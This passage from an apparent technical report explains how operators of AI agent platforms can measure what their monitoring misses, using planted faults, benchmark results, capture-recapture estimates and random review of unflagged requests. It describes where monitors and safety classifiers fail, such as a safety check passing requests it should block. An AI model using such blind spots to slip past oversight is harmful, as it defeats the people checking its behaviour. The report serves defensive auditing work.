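If the operator plants 30 faults and the monitoring finds them all, *m* is about 10 per cent. To bring *m* down to 1 per cent, the operator would have to plant about 300 faults and find them all. If the monitoring missed two of the 30, the true miss rate could be almost 20 per cent.

This limit applies only to the kind of fault the operator planted. Finding 30 wrong model versions is no evidence that the monitoring can find a missing document. The 30 tests also have to be reasonably independent, so planting the same fault 30 times on one server in one afternoon is much weaker evidence than planting it on different servers, at different times and under different loads.

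A planted fault can also be too easy to find. If the operator opens all its test accounts from its own office network, a classifier may detect the network instead of the misuse. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, a benchmark for methods of auditing AI agents, set five conditions that planted faults have to meet before the results count as evidence:

1. The fault corresponds to a documented kind of failure.
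2. No simple rule can find it from a side effect of the planting.
3. Runs with and without the fault are otherwise similar.
4. The label does not depend on the method under test.
5. People confirm that it is a real fault.

Zhao and colleagues planted two sets of faults, and neither met all five conditions. In one set, a simple rule found every fault because the planting process had left a telltale mark. The researchers published the results but did not count them as evidence. Few operators will have time to check every condition so carefully, but they can quickly try a few crude rules on the planted faults, which can reveal an obvious mark.

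### Published tests with planted faults

The most detailed recent test of fault detection from traces is AgentChaosBench. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, planted ten types of fault in five multi-agent applications. They collected 250 traces with a fault and 25 without, removed all signs that the faults had been planted, and asked five language models to list the most likely faults. For two of the models, the table shows how many of each fault type's 25 traces had the right answer among the model's top three guesses.

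| Planted fault | DeepSeek-v4-pro | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| A tool returns an error | 24 | 25 |
| A request to another agent times out | 23 | 20 |
| A tool takes 15 seconds longer than usual | 11 | 9 |
| A task goes to the wrong agent | 10 | 3 |
| A tool's output is altered | 4 | 5 |
| A safety check passes a request it should block | 1 | 1 |
| An oversized response fills the model's context | 0 | 1 |
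| No fault, correctly recognised | 22 | 24 |

Both models found most of the faults that produced an error message and very few of those that did not. Giving the models a normal run of the same task for comparison helped with some faults, and raised Qwen3-14B's success rate on oversized responses by 55 percentage points. The comparison did not help with the safety check, because the record showed "pass" in both runs. To find that fault, as with the kettle refund, a monitor must be given the rule that the system broke.

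These results probably understate what good monitoring can do. The models had no special training, and they had to name the type of fault, which is harder than noticing that something is wrong. A simple rule that compared each tool's response time with its usual time might catch most of the 15-second delays, but Zhang and colleagues left rule-based detectors for later work. They also found that DeepSeek changed its first guess on 48 per cent of traces when they ran the test again. An operator that uses a model as a monitor should therefore repeat each test, because a model that finds a fault once may miss it the next time.

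Detecting a fault is also easier than finding where it began. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tested five language models on 216 artificial traces with a fault and 96 without. Given only the fields that fit OpenTelemetry's general format, the models detected almost every fault but located its origin in at most 0.5 per cent of cases. With complete records, they located it in 34 to 97 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The high detection rate is weak evidence about silent failures, because each faulty trace ended with a check that compared the result with the correct one and reported a mismatch. In some tests, the records fitted two origins equally well, but two of the models still named a single origin every time. Incident responders should therefore check a model's explanation before relying on it.

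Faults in the hardware that runs a model can be just as hard to locate. In *Beyond Microservices*, Scheinert, Becker and colleagues (2026) planted 120 faults in a small model-serving system and tested 24 methods for finding the faulty component among six. They gave each method the time the fault began, so they did not test whether it would have raised an alarm. The best method was right every time when a processor was overloaded, but when the researchers halved a graphics chip's power limit, the best method was right only 37 per cent of the time. They planted the power fault equally often in three of the components, so always naming the same one of those three would have been right 33 per cent of the time.

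The slower chip delayed replies, but the usual figures for its activity and memory use did not change. An operator could have noticed the delay by timing each token, but not by watching those figures alone. Scheinert and colleagues also suspect that the network delays they introduced disrupted the programs that collect telemetry. An operator can detect such disruption by sending a known request every minute and raising an alarm if its record does not arrive.

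Whether monitoring detects a wrong model version depends on the test and on how much the version differs from the intended one. Chauvin and colleagues found that log-probability tracking could detect a single step of additional training. But in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, none of three statistical tests reliably detected mildly compressed versions of two models. Ordinary benchmarks may also miss compression, because compressed and original models get similar scores, according to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025). An operator should therefore plant several substitutes, from a very different model to a slightly compressed one. Failing to detect the compressed one matters less if its answers are as good as the original's.

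Some researchers plant faults to test whether an agent copes with them, rather than whether anyone notices. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) and *AgentCheck* (2026) both take this approach. In *AgentCheck*, five agent set-ups coped with about 92 per cent of faults in running a tool but only 48 per cent of faults in the data it returned. Bad data is also harder to monitor, because the tool call itself succeeds. Model judges may not solve this problem. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cites a test of five judges with five kinds of instructions on runs that only appeared to succeed. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

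None of these studies planted faults on a commercial platform to see whether the operator's alarms and staff would respond, and none used rule-breaking accounts to test abuse monitoring. These studies are a good guide to which faults to plant, but an operator can learn its own miss rate only by running its own tests.

### Comparing telemetry with users' reports

Planted faults cover only failures that somebody has thought of. To estimate how many real incidents nobody has found, an operator can check how many incidents appear in both of two separate sources. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way. They mark and release one catch, then see what share of a later catch has marks.

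Suppose that in one year telemetry finds 40 incidents and users report 30, with 12 on both lists.

| | Reported by users | Not reported by users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by telemetry | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Not found by telemetry | 18 | 42 (estimate) | 60 (estimate) |
| Total | 30 | 70 (estimate) | 100 (estimate) |

Telemetry found 12 of the 30 incidents that users reported, or 40 per cent. If it also found 40 per cent of all incidents, then its 40 incidents imply a total of 100. In general,

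$$N = \frac{n_1\,n_2}{a} \qquad\text{and}\qquad x = \frac{b\,c}{a}$$

where *N* is the estimated total, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers on the two lists, *a* is the number on both, *b* and *c* are the numbers on only one list, and *x* is the number on neither. Here *x* is 28 × 18 / 12, or 42. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* used this formula to estimate how many deaths were missing from both official and church records.

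With so few incidents, the estimate is rough. *Hepatitis A surveillance* uses a version of the formula that corrects for small numbers. Applied here, that version gives a total of about 97, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 65 to 129. Since the two lists contain 58 different incidents, the number that nobody found could be from about 7 to 71.

The method also assumes that the two sources are independent, and they often aren't. Suppose there are 100 incidents: 50 obvious ones, such as garbled replies, and 50 subtle ones. Telemetry finds 70 per cent of the obvious ones and 10 per cent of the subtle ones, which makes 40. Users report 50 per cent and 10 per cent, which makes 30. About 18 incidents will be on both lists, so the formula will give a total of only 67. The operator would think that both sources had missed 15 incidents, when the true number was 48.

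The estimate is too low because both sources tend to find the same obvious incidents, which makes the overlap large. An incident that neither source could find, like a refund that pleases the customer and triggers no error, doesn't affect the estimate. The operator should therefore treat 100 as a likely minimum if it suspects this overlap.

The estimate can also be too high. This happens if the operator repairs the faults it detects before users notice them, because the overlap will then be small. Poor matching has the same effect. If staff failed to match four of the 12 shared incidents, the estimate would rise from 100 to 150. Response identifiers and times make matching easier.

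*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because it is impossible to tell from two alone whether they are independent. The operator's third source could be a random check by staff.

### Reviewing requests that raised no alarm

In a random check, people grade a random sample of the requests that the monitoring passed as normal. The shop's model judge from the earlier example flags 8 per cent of replies, and 40 per cent of its flags are real failures. In a month with 60,000 replies, it would find 1,920 failures and pass 55,200 replies. If staff grade 300 of those passed replies at random and find three failures, the judge probably missed about 550 failures and found about 78 per cent of them all. Because this estimate rests on only three failures, the true share found could be anywhere from about 55 to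 94 per cent.

Random checks stop being practical when failures are rare. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure, reviewers have to read about three divided by the failure rate. At two minutes per request, the work increases quickly:

| Failures among requests without an alarm | Requests to review | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 |
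| 1 in 2 million | 6 million | 200,000 |

The last row matches the earlier example of misuse, in which a classifier missed five harmful requests among 10 million a day. If reviewers read 300 of the 10 million and found none that were harmful, they could conclude only that the rate was probably below 1 per cent, which would allow for up to 100,000 harmful requests a day.

Reviewers can find missed requests more quickly by concentrating on riskier traffic, such as requests that scored just below the alarm threshold. If half of the missed requests were among the 1 per cent of traffic closest to the threshold, the review time would fall from 200,000 hours to 4,000. But this would reveal only failures that scored close to the threshold, and the most serious ones may be requests the classifier scored as completely harmless. Planted test accounts are a better way to look for those.

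Reviewers also need the right facts, such as the shop's current returns policy. Under zero data retention, the customer has to do the review.

### Questions for a platform operator

A customer or auditor can ask an operator the following questions. The answers should include numbers and dates, because "we monitor continuously" would be true even of a system that finds only 5 per cent of faults.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
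|---|---|
| Which failures do you monitor, and which do you leave to customers? | A list of alarms and the people responsible for them, covering the six categories of monitoring that Rao and colleagues describe |
| What share of planted faults did you find in the past year? | The number planted and found for each type of fault, with dates and the false alarms in normal runs |
| How quickly does a person respond? | Times of the fault, the alarm and the first human action, for both planted faults and real incidents |
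| How often do customers notice a problem before you do? | A list of incidents with the source and time of each first report, including those on both lists |
| Do you review requests that raised no alarm? | The sample size, how staff chose it, what they could read and how many failures they found |
| How do you know that your logs are complete? | A comparison of requests received with records stored, and the results of known test requests |
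| Which traffic can you not check? | The share of requests under zero data retention, and the checks that still run on them |
| Can you trace one faulty reply? | The model version, server pool and filter result for a response identifier that the customer chooses |
| What did you change after your last missed incident? | The review, the new alarm, and a test in which the operator planted the same fault again |

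The operator should give counts as well as percentages. A detection rate of 97 per cent could mean 29 out of 30 faults or 2,910 out of 3,000, and the larger test is much stronger evidence.

An operator may refuse to publish its results on misuse detection because they could help attackers. That is a reasonable objection to publishing exact rules and thresholds, but the operator can still show them to an independent auditor under a confidentiality agreement. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the number of missing log entries or the time it took to detect a wrong model version.

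Customers can do some of the testing themselves. The shop can remove a document from a test copy of its own index, or send the operator a response identifier and measure how long it takes to reply with the model version. The shop should get written permission before opening a test account to break the platform's rules, because if the abuse monitoring works, the operator may suspend the shop's real account as well.
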